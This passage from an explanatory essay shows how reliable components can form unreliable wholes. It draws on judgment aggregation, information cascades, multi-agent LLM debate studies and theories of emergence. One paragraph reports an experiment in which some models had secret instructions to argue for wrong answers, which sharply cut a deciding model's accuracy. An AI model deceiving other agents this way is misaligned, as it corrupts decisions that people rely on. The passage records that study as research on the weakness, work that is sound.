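| Vote, calculated from the separate models | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from actual votes | 1.2–5.0% |
| Vote, calculated with a voting step that fails 5% of the time | 8.3–10.8% |

Voting did not clearly beat the best model, which made no mistakes, because the other two could outvote it when both failed. On chemicals with several hazard statements, one of them failed in 7 of 69 runs and the other in 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 4.3 per cent of the time. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80 per cent of requests would involve such chemicals, so these joint failures alone would give voting a failure rate of about 3.5 per cent.

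In the actual runs, the two weaker models never failed together, and the vote corrected 36 of their 37 mistakes. The exception came when a server error removed one model's answer. A fallback rule then required the remaining two to agree, and one of them had left out a code. The vote's only observed failure therefore involved a rule that the network used in the calculation did not include.

The sample is too small to settle much. The middle model's mistakes all concerned a single chemical, and when Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, they could not distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's. The vote protects only against mistakes in reading the page. If the first agent found the wrong page, all three models would read it.

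### Contracts without a specification

Assume-guarantee reasoning would require a contract for each of these models, and both the assumption and the guarantee are hard to write. The assumption has to specify which inputs are acceptable, but a language model accepts almost any text, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a request may be unusual. The guarantee has to specify what the model will output, but developers train a model on examples instead of building it to a specification that would settle this. "The answer is true" is clear enough, but nobody knows how to prove that a model meets this guarantee for every input. It is much easier to guarantee that an answer has the right form, such as a list of valid hazard codes, but a list in that form can still leave out a code.

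Testing can partly replace proof. But Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. This limit matters more when models are connected, because the output of one is the input of the next. If developers update the first model, it may start to produce text unlike anything they used to test the second.

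Another approach is to check what the model produces instead of guaranteeing the model itself. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks. Only 40 of its 100 first attempts were valid. When a conventional program checked each plan and explained the errors so that GPT-4 could try again, 88 of the final plans were valid. If the checker works, a robot that carries out only the plans that pass will never carry out an invalid one, however bad the planner is, but some problems will go unsolved. The choice of checker is crucial, since GPT-4 itself accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans when asked to judge them. Even the conventional checker can guarantee only that a plan obeys the rules programmed into the checker, so a robot may still drop a block while carrying out a valid plan.

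### When the inference is valid

We can validly infer that a whole meets a requirement from the reliability of its parts if four conditions hold:

1. Each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption is true. The orbiter's ground program did not.
2. The other components or the surroundings make every assumption true. The thermometer did not do this for the alarm.
3. The reasoning has a starting point, so that no guarantee depends on itself.
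4. The guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole, with every term used in the same sense throughout. The lander's written specifications for its sensors and software did not imply that the engines would keep running until touchdown.

A system that does not satisfy these conditions may still meet its requirement, by luck or because one error cancels another, but the reliability of its parts does not guarantee that it will.

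If the components sometimes break their guarantees but the other conditions always hold, the whole fails no more often than the sum of the components' failure rates, provided those rates are for the cases the system actually handles. The same kind of limit applies to an argument from uncertain premises.

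## How groups of accurate members reach false conclusions

A proof guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true and every step preserves truth. Groups often assess an argument by voting on each statement. The guarantee can then fail even if every member reasons correctly, because a different majority may accept each premise.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

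| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each judge's are consistent. The defendant owes nothing if the court votes only on liability, but he has to pay if it votes on the other two questions and applies the law to the results. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in the 1980s, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

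*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) points out that whenever a group votes on logically connected questions, its decisions can be inconsistent even if each member's views are consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. It can arise even when the votes are months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to leave all other spending alone. Each decision could have a majority behind it even if every member thinks the party can afford only two of the three.

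In *Collective Wisdom*, List uses a historical example from Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to choose between a parliament with one chamber and one with two. Its members fell into three groups of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would provide it. The radicals also wanted stability, but thought two chambers would undermine it. The reactionaries agreed with the moderates that two chambers would bring stability, but opposed them because they wanted the regime to fail. Most members therefore wanted stability, and most thought two chambers would bring it, but most voted against two chambers. Elster thinks the result might have been the opposite if the Assembly had voted on those two premises and everyone had been honest, though he doubts they would have been.

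### Ten inspectors and a sound rocket

Poor judges might explain this muddle, since at least two of them are wrong about a premise whatever the truth about the contract. A worse problem is that a group can reach a false conclusion even when its members are nearly always right.

Suppose a rocket is safe to launch if and only if ten components are all sound, and all ten are sound. Ten inspectors each examine every component. Each inspector clears nine and wrongly suspects one, and no two suspect the same component.

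Suppose ten inspectors check a safe rocket with ten components, all of them sound. Each inspector wrongly judges a different component to be faulty and is right about the other nine. Nine of the ten inspectors therefore clear each component, so the majority is right about all ten. But every inspector believes that some component is faulty, so all ten wrongly conclude that the rocket is unsafe.

None of the inspectors has reasoned badly. The claim that all ten components are sound is false if even one is faulty, so a single mistaken suspicion is enough to lead an inspector to the wrong conclusion. The preface paradox relies on the same fact. Hiring more inspectors of the same kind would not help. If there were a hundred, with a different ten suspecting each component, 90 per cent would still clear each component and all hundred would still vote against the launch. Someone who saw only the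 final vote would have no reason to doubt it, because it would not show that the inspectors had cleared each component by nine to one.

List and Pettit give a smaller example of the same pattern. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the guard is worth buying only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different claim. Each claim therefore has a two-to-one majority, but nobody supports the purchase.

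### Why it takes three propositions

Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member. If that member is consistent, the two propositions those majorities accept cannot contradict each other. But three majorities may have no member in common, so three propositions can each have majority support even if no consistent person could accept all three.

According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), majority voting among consistent members can produce a contradiction exactly when the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were left out. In the court example, these are "there was a valid contract", "he broke it" and "he is not liable". In the rocket example there are eleven, made up of ten propositions that a particular component is sound and one that some component is not. If the questions are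 unconnected, or connected only in pairs, majority voting among consistent members cannot produce a contradiction.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A natural response is to look for something better than majority voting. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the judgments of several members into one collective judgment. List and Pettit considered groups that judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They asked whether any aggregation rule could meet four conditions:

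1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two members exchanged all their judgments, the result would be the same.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
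4. Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete, so it accepts either each proposition or its denial. They are consistent, so it never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, so it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four.

The judges' table is enough to prove this for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the claim that the first two are not both true, so by completeness it must accept that they are both true. That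 implies there was a valid contract, which the group has rejected.

The argument extends to larger groups. In a group of five, two members could accept both premises, one only the first, one only the second and one neither, so the three propositions again have equal support. Any larger odd number allows a similar arrangement. In a group with an even number of members, half could accept that both premises are true while the other half deny it. Under the rule, the group would then have to accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

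List reports that dropping anonymity achieves little. For questions connected like those in the court, any rule that meets the other three conditions produces either one particular member's answer to every question or the opposite of that member's answer to every question.

Groups can also relax one of the other conditions. Majority voting is safe if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. When the number of members is odd, the person in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the group is as consistent as that person. Discussion may bring a group closer to such an arrangement. But the ten inspectors cannot line up this way, because each inspector who is the only one to suspect some component would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are more than two such inspectors.

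A group can also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions undecided. With k questions and consistent members, it will never contradict itself if it accepts only propositions supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The inspectors have eleven questions, so they would need more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Only 90 per cent of them clear each component, so the group would take no view on any component and lose all its true judgments. It would accept only the false proposition that some component is faulty.

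### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Many groups relax systematicity instead, by treating some questions as premises. In premise-based voting, members vote on the premises and the group draws the conclusion that follows. The result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent. In conclusion-based voting, members vote only on the conclusion. The group takes no position on the premises, so it cannot contradict itself, but it also cannot give reasons for its conclusion.

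List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares how well premise-based and conclusion-based voting find the truth when members are right about each of two premises 65 per cent of the time. If both premises are true and a member's judgments on them are independent, the member has a 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent, chance of accepting both, and so will probably reject the true conclusion. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority in a large group of independent members will almost always accept each premise but reject the conclusion. In a committee of 101, premise-based voting would give the true conclusion more than 99 per cent of the time, and conclusion-based voting only about 6 per cent.

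The rocket team can reach the wrong verdict even if the inspectors' mistakes are not neatly arranged. By the same calculation, if each inspector is right about each component 90 per cent of the time, independently, an inspector will clear a sound rocket only 35 per cent of the time. A large team would therefore almost always vote not to launch it. We could expect most inspectors to clear it only if they were right about each component more than 93 per cent of the time.

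Conclusion-based voting does better than premise-based voting when members can tell that something is wrong but not what. List imagines a panel judging the safety of a space shuttle. If there is a fault, each expert has a better than even chance of recognising the risk but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part. Most experts will correctly reject the launch. But because they blame different parts, a premise-based panel, which votes on each part separately, will clear every part and approve a dangerous shuttle.

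Suppose one of the rocket's components had really been faulty and the ten inspectors had voted as before. Their unanimous verdict on the rocket would have been true, and their nine-to-one vote to pass the faulty component would have been wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the votes alone which procedure to trust. We also need to know whether the members are better at judging the parts or the whole.

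Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to be dishonest. Judge 1 believes that the defendant is not liable, but premise-based voting produces the opposite verdict. If the judge pretended to doubt the premise about the contract, the majority would reject that premise and the defendant would not be held liable. Members who care most about the verdict may therefore not report the accurate judgments that the procedure needs.

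### Can a group believe what none of its members believes?

If the inspectors adopt premise-based voting, their report will declare the rocket safe although none of them thinks it is. Such cases are central to List and Pettit's view that some groups have beliefs of their own. They argue, roughly, that a group that acts on its judgments and answers for them has to keep them consistent. The theorem shows that it cannot always do this while also settling each question by its members' views on that question, so it must sometimes hold a view that differs from theirs. They conclude that if this view guides what the group says and does, as a person's beliefs guide that person, we have as much reason to call it a belief as we do in the person's case.

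List and Pettit do not assume that a group is anything more than its members and the way they are organised, but that organisation matters. List says an expert panel or the committee that sets interest rates might count as having judgments, whereas a random crowd of pedestrians does not, because it has no way of forming a joint view.

Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, object that belief requires consciousness. To believe something is to take it to be true, which is more than acting as if it were. They borrow the example of a military commander who, lacking reliable reports, assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill. He gives the same orders as a commander who was sure of it, but he does not believe it. They argue that a believer must also be disposed to judge consciously, after considering the question with a clear head, that the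 enemy is there. If a group has no consciousness of its own, it lacks this disposition and therefore has no beliefs.

A defender of group belief could answer that the two commanders would soon behave differently. The one who is only assuming would send out scouts, hold back some reserves and drop the assumption at the first report against it. Organisations draw the same distinction when they treat one claim as a working assumption and another as a finding. Overgaard and Salice would reply that no pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, which leads to the familiar dispute about whether belief is a pattern of dispositions or something more.

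### Does the theorem apply to a mind made of modules?

Some cognitive scientists think the mind consists partly of modules, specialised systems for tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences. For several reasons, the theorem does not imply that such a mind must either contradict itself or obey a single module.

Modules usually handle different tasks. A system that recognises faces produces no judgments about grammar, so its outputs can't be combined with those of a grammar system by voting. Where modules do overlap, the brain need not treat them equally. It can rely on sight for where something is and on hearing for when it happened, which violates both anonymity and systematicity.

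The theorem also concerns only yes-or-no judgments. If we read each judge's "yes" as 100 per cent confidence and each "no" as zero, the judges' average confidence is 67 per cent that there was a contract, 67 per cent that the defendant broke it, and 33 per cent that he is liable. One person could consistently hold all three degrees of confidence. The contradiction returns only if we round each figure to a yes or a no. A brain that averaged its modules' probability estimates would therefore avoid the problem until it had to give yes-or-no answers to several connected questions at once.

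The theorem applies to computer systems that ask several models the same connected questions and take the majority answer to each. In the system for finding a chemical's hazard codes, for instance, three models voted on each code separately, so the final list could be one that none of them had given. If a rule linked three or more of the codes, the final list could break that rule even if every model's own list satisfied it.

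### Information cascades

So far, the members of these groups have made up their minds separately. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed what can happen when people see others' choices before making their own.

Suppose that either A or B is true, and that the two are equally likely at first. People choose between them one at a time. Each person receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the truth two thirds of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Each person chooses the answer that seems more likely, or tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

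Suppose that A is in fact true:

1. The first person has only her own signal, so she chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.
2. The second person can infer the first person's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Both therefore choose A with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6), which is 5/9. Both choose B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3), which is 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently.
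4. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.
5. If they choose the same answer, the third person should choose it too, whatever her own signal.

Suppose the first two people choose A but the third person's signal points to B. The first choice favours A by 2 to 1, and the second by only 5 to 4, because it may have come from a coin toss. Her own signal favours B by 2 to 1. Together these leave A ahead by 5 to 4, so she is right to ignore her signal and choose A. The fourth person learns nothing new from her choice, so he faces the same evidence and also chooses A whatever his own signal. Everyone afterwards does the same, which is called an information cascade.

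Each pair of people starts a cascade on B, the false answer, with probability 2/9 and a cascade on A with probability 5/9. The group therefore eventually settles on B with probability 2/9 ÷ 7/9, or 2/7. After ten people, the probability that no cascade has begun is less than one in a thousand.

A crowd of thousands is wrong two sevenths of the time, or about 29 per cent, which is hardly better than the 33 per cent for a single person who follows her own signal. If 101 people announced their signals instead, the majority of the signals would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The group's members have the information needed to settle the question, but nearly all of it stays private.

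Everyone in this example makes the best use of the available evidence, and the error arises because the arrangement limits what they can see. Those limits also make a cascade easy to overturn. The agreement of a thousand people may rest on the signals of two, so one good piece of public evidence can outweigh it. People in real groups often explain their choices, which should make cascades less common than in the model.

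### Networks that share a bias

Sharing more information does not always help. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of how teams navigate ships, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins used small networks to simulate people interpreting a situation. Each unit in a network stands for a possible fact. Units for compatible facts excite each other and units for conflicting facts inhibit each other, so the network settles into one coherent interpretation. A network that starts out leaning towards one interpretation tends to keep it despite evidence against it, as people with confirmation bias do.

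Hutchins then connected several networks so that activity in one influenced the corresponding units in the others. When the connections were strong from the start, networks that initially favored the same interpretation reinforced each other and quickly settled on it, even if the evidence supported a different one. The group could therefore be more biased than any member would be alone. Weaker connections gave each network more time to respond to the evidence. Many American courts take a similar precaution by forbidding jurors to discuss a case until they have heard all of it.

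This suggests that good habits for an individual may not be good habits for a group. The philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks defended a general version of this claim in *The Independence Thesis* (2011), arguing that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. In their models, learners repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs and see the results of their neighbours' choices. One test of a method of choosing is whether it eventually leads the learner to the best option. They proved that some methods pass this test when used alone but fail it in a group, and that others do the reverse.

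Suppose one treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and another cures 60 per cent. A doctor who stubbornly uses the same treatment for her whole career will never find out which is better. But if half the doctors in a country stubbornly use one treatment, half use the other, and they all publish their results, anyone who reads the results can tell. A more sensible doctor would try both, and gradually cut back on the one that looked worse as results came in. Working alone, she would gather results slowly and keep trying both for years. But if a large group of such doctors shared their results, one early run of bad luck could lead them all to give up the better treatment at the same time.

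Whether a method is good can therefore depend on who else uses it, and a group may need some members to persist with an unpopular view longer than their own evidence justifies. The proofs do not establish how common such cases are, which depends on how people actually learn and communicate.

### Language models that deliberate

Researchers can observe these effects in language models by having several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. A fair test needs a comparison group, since a model may change its answer just because it gets a second chance.

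In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with solitary reflection by giving three fairly small open models 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Three copies of the same model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. On questions with a known answer, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote of independent copies for two of the models, while the gain for the third was smaller and could have been chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after solitary reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. By one measure, debate left the three copies equivalent to roughly one independent voter.

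Debate may make individual members more accurate without improving the group's decision. On questions where the models had disagreed, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that individual accuracy was 42.17 per cent when models reflected alone and 45.87 per cent when they read each other's reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both conditions. This can happen because converting a lone dissenter to the right answer raises the members' average accuracy but does not change the majority answer.

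Disagreement within a group can fall very quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies to judge whether computer programs were correct. After judging alone, each model saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. On 291 programs that could be followed through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When models changed their verdicts, 96.3 per cent of the changes were towards the majority they had been shown.

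Shu's controls suggest that conformity explains only part of the rise in unanimity. The table shows how much of the rise occurred when the models were given less information.

| What the models saw before judging again | Share of the full rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other models | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The real verdicts without any reasoning | 91.5% |
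| The real verdicts with reasoning | 100% |

Most of the convergence happened when models merely looked at the program again. Seeing the other models' arguments added little to seeing their verdicts. The random verdicts still had an effect, since 89.5 per cent of the changes they induced followed the random majority.

When the panel stops disagreeing, its errors become harder to spot. Before the debate, the vote was split on two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on some test cases. This corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate and in none afterwards, because one vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. The benefit was small even before the debate, since the 8 corrections involved just two programs.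 The results also reflect easy cases more than hard ones. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because some model gave an unreadable answer, and the dropped programs were far more likely to have split the panel.

Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers after reading their peers' responses, before the models had written any reasoning of their own. In one of the three models, 65.4 per cent of these changes were already fixed at that point, compared with 22.3 per cent of the changes it made when reflecting alone. The explanation such a model then writes may therefore justify a decision it has already made. That decision may still be reasonable, because the model has just read its peers' reasoning, which influenced it more than their bare answers did.

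A bigger concern is that whether members keep their answers may depend more on how many others agree with them than on whether they are right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined panels of AI judges in which some judges had been led towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one. In three-judge panels without diversity, deliberation reduced the accuracy of the well-informed judges from 97.1 to 84.7 per cent and raised that of the misled judges from 3.9 to 15.3 per cent. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8 per cent of the time, more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

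A majority can also be dishonest. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make a final decision after reading the opinions of five others. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the models tested, which dated mainly from 2024, coped with one or two such opponents, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. One model was right less than 10 per cent of the time when all five argued for a wrong answer. Following a majority is often sensible when its members are honest and independent, but the deciding model had no way to detect that these were not.

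### When deliberation helps

Deliberation does sometimes improve on independent judgments. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, formed groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs, where the true number ranged from 38 to 589. Each model made its own estimate, and the three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a number.

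The average of the three models' estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the number they agreed on was off by about 2.5. (These figures convert the study's measure, an average of squared logarithms, into ordinary multiples.) The models' private estimates after the discussion were also better than their original ones. Seeing each other's numbers without discussing them helped too, but less. Discussion brought similar gains when models predicted whether human reviewers had accepted or rejected 100 research papers, and when they forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion.

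Copies of a model may not benefit from one another because they tend to make the same mistakes. That fits the weak results of Batra and colleagues, who used only copies. But diversity alone is not enough, because Shu's seven models came from seven companies and their accuracy barely changed. The type of task may also matter. Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, so a group can improve by moving towards the middle, whereas a verdict on a program is either right or wrong. Shu's models also saw only extracts from one another's reasoning, while the models estimating disks had a conversation. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested diversity and conversation separately, but only on numerical tasks, so it is unclear whether a fuller discussion would have made Shu's panel more accurate.

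Groups may also reach false conclusions when members withhold their disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) proposes a simple mathematical model based on how often an agent is right on its own and how often it withholds dissent. In this model, a group can recover from a wrong initial majority if dissenters speak up and prompt the others to reconsider and find the right answer. If dissenters stay silent, the group is more likely to keep the wrong answer.

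A group can protect itself by recording every member's judgment before discussion begins. If everyone ends up agreeing, the group can then check whether they agreed at the start. Shu similarly recommends running any outside check before the models see one another's verdicts, when split votes still indicate which decisions most need checking.

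## Emergence and the properties that depend on organisation

The ten inspectors clear the rocket if they vote on each component, but ground it if they vote on the rocket as a whole. Their conclusion depends on how they organise the vote as well as on what each of them thinks. Mass doesn't depend on organisation, since a pile of bricks has the same mass however it is stacked. Philosophers call properties like mass aggregative. Many call properties that depend on organisation emergent, although they also use that word for much stronger claims.

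### Wimsatt's four tests

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, counts a property of a whole as aggregative only if it passes four tests:

1. Swapping parts: rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, makes no difference to the property.
2. Changing the number of parts: adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. Taking apart and reassembling: dividing the system into groups of parts and recombining the groups makes no difference.
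4. Absence of interaction: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass passes all four. Three two-kilogram bricks have a mass of six kilograms in any order, and a fourth adds two more. We can weigh them in groups and add up the results, and no brick makes another heavier. Volume fails the fourth test, because salt and water take up less room once the salt has dissolved. (Strictly, even mass is only nearly aggregative. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately.)

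Truth-reliability does badly on every test. Suppose the converter in the repaired frost warning consists of two devices, one that multiplies by 1.8 and one that then adds 32. If we swap them, a reading of minus 5 becomes 27 and then 48.6, so the alarm doesn't sound even though it is freezing. Both devices still do their arithmetic correctly, but the system now misses any frost milder than about minus 14.

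Reliability fails the second test, even though it is still a percentage after we add a part. When we add a brick to a pile, the new mass is always the old mass plus the brick's, but reliability follows no such rule. Adding a converter to the original frost warning makes it right at every temperature, while adding a second, identical converter makes it miss any frost milder than about minus 18.

Majority voting fails the third test because grouping the voters changes how reliable the result is. If nine independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If they vote in three groups of three, and the majority of the groups decides, the result is right only 71.6 per cent of the time. Voting also fails the fourth test, because what each member contributes depends on the others. In a group of three, a member can change the outcome only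 when the other two disagree.

These failures are hard to see in some arrangements. Wimsatt describes amplifiers connected in series, each of which multiplies a signal. If they multiply by 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total gain is 120 in any order, so they appear to pass every test. But if we connect them as two parallel branches of two and add the outputs, the total is 26 when 2 is paired with 3 and 23 when 2 is paired with 4. The amplifiers passed only because we kept them in series. The reliability of a chain of independent steps is also a product, so it looks aggregative for the same reason. Wimsatt thinks people make this mistake constantly because they forget which conditions they held fixed.

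In Wimsatt's sense, emergence is common and need not be mysterious. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected in a loop with a voltage source can form a circuit that oscillates. None of these parts oscillates alone, but an engineer can calculate the circuit's frequency from their properties and how they are connected.

### Parts that hardly affect one another

Even when the arrangement matters, we can sometimes study the parts almost separately. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly across subsystems.

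Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles of equal size at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has two more at 14 and 18. Within hours, the first room is about 20 degrees throughout and the second about 16. Over the following days, both approach 18.

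More generally, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. To predict the first room's temperature next week, for example, we need the average temperature next door but not the temperature of each cubicle. An engineer can therefore learn a lot about such a system by testing its subsystems one at a time.

The approximation fails if the connections are strong, and it can also fail if enough time passes. If someone knocks a hole in the wall, a cubicle's temperature will depend on the particular cubicle on the other side. Someone who took readings for only a few hours might conclude that the rooms do not affect each other, and a short test of a component can miss a weak influence that takes weeks to build up.

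Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature. To explain why hierarchies are common, he told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever a watchmaker is interrupted, the unfinished assembly he is working on falls apart. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines those, while the other adds all 1,000 parts in a single run. Simon estimated that if there is a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second man takes about 4,000 times as long (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). Complex things should therefore evolve much faster if built from stable units.

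Some systems do not divide neatly into parts. *Complex systems* (2011) points out that labour unions and business lobby groups influence politics without being part of the state, and that they also belong to other systems. The biologist Richard Levins, whose ideas Wimsatt develops, contrasted circuits, whose parts engineers can fully describe in isolation, with systems whose parts evolved together and may not be clearly separable. A trained neural network may be more like the second kind, because training adjusts the weights in all its layers together.

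### Weak and strong emergence

We can predict the behaviour of a nearly decomposable system as a whole while ignoring most of the detail, but in other systems we may have to follow every detail. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a state of a whole weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts' rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours. A row of three live cells switches between horizontal and vertical for ever, so we can tell without simulating anything that a horizontal row will be horizontal after a million steps. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows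 irregularly, throwing off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

According to Bedau, even a perfect calculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent state, because no shortcut exists. The absence of a shortcut is hard to prove for a particular pattern, since somebody may find one later. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that the definition also counts merely random behaviour as emergent. It proposes requiring the large-scale behaviour to have a pattern whose description is shorter than a list of every detail.

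Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the level below. The philosopher C. D. Broad made the same kind of claim in 1925, when he imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who could perceive things at the microscopic scale. According to the website Closer To Truth, Broad thought the archangel could deduce the microscopic structure of ammonia but not its smell. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and that we need additional basic laws to connect it with physical processes.

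Bedau criticised a version of strong emergence in which the whole has power over its parts that does not come from the parts working together. He found this "uncomfortably like magic", and complained that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old. His objection does not refute Chalmers, because there could be laws connecting brains with consciousness even if consciousness never moved a particle. If consciousness did move particles in ways that the laws governing them do not allow, current physics would be wrong about what happens inside our heads, and there is no good evidence of that.

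### What is left for a belief to cause?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that even people who reject strong emergence have trouble explaining how beliefs cause anything. Suppose a householder falsely believes there is frost outside and covers her plants. Kim's exclusion argument then has five premises:

1. Her belief is not identical to any physical state of her brain.
2. Her mental states depend on her brain, so they cannot change unless it does.
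3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Something in her brain and body was therefore enough to move her arms.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at once.
5. People's actions do not generally have two independent causes.

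It follows that her belief did not cause her to cover the plants. The second premise rules out the belief causing the movement indirectly, through a decision. The decision also depends on her brain, so the belief could produce it only by producing a physical state that already had a sufficient physical cause.

Kim gave up the first premise for beliefs. He thought we could identify a belief, in each case, with whatever physical state does the belief's job, and that state causes behaviour. The usual objection is that people with different brains, and perhaps machines, can share a belief. Kim could answer that their different physical states do the same job, but then "the belief that there is frost" would not name one kind of state with the same causal powers in everyone.

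Others reject the fourth premise, because a belief and the brain state it depends on are not independent in the way two assassins are. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's being scarlet is enough to make it peck, but its being red is still relevant. "Red" is the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Perhaps the householder's belief is related to her exact brain state as red is to scarlet.

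The interventionist reply, based on James Woodward's theory of causation, explains why such answers are better. Roughly, the theory holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second while other relevant factors stay fixed. If we convinced the householder that the air was warm, she would leave the plants uncovered, but if we altered a few neurons in a way that left her belief intact, she would still cover them. So whether she covers the plants depends on her belief rather than on the exact state of her neurons.

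Michael Baumgartner objected that we cannot carry out the test properly, because the belief depends on the brain and cannot change while the brain stays fixed. Woodward answered that it makes no sense to hold something fixed when it has to change along with the thing we are testing. That seems right, since testing whether red attracts pigeons doesn't require changing a card's colour while keeping it scarlet. Kim could still complain that the theory is about what makes a difference to her movements, when he wanted to know what produces them.

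There is some evidence that changing beliefs or giving instructions is a useful way to influence a brain. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes research in which monkeys and people learned to associate pairs of symbols. Trial and error gradually produced a particular organisation of activity in the hippocampus, but a spoken explanation could produce the same organisation in people within minutes. This shows that it is sometimes possible to change what neurons do by changing what a person understands. It does not disprove Kim's third premise, because speech also reaches the brain through a physical process.

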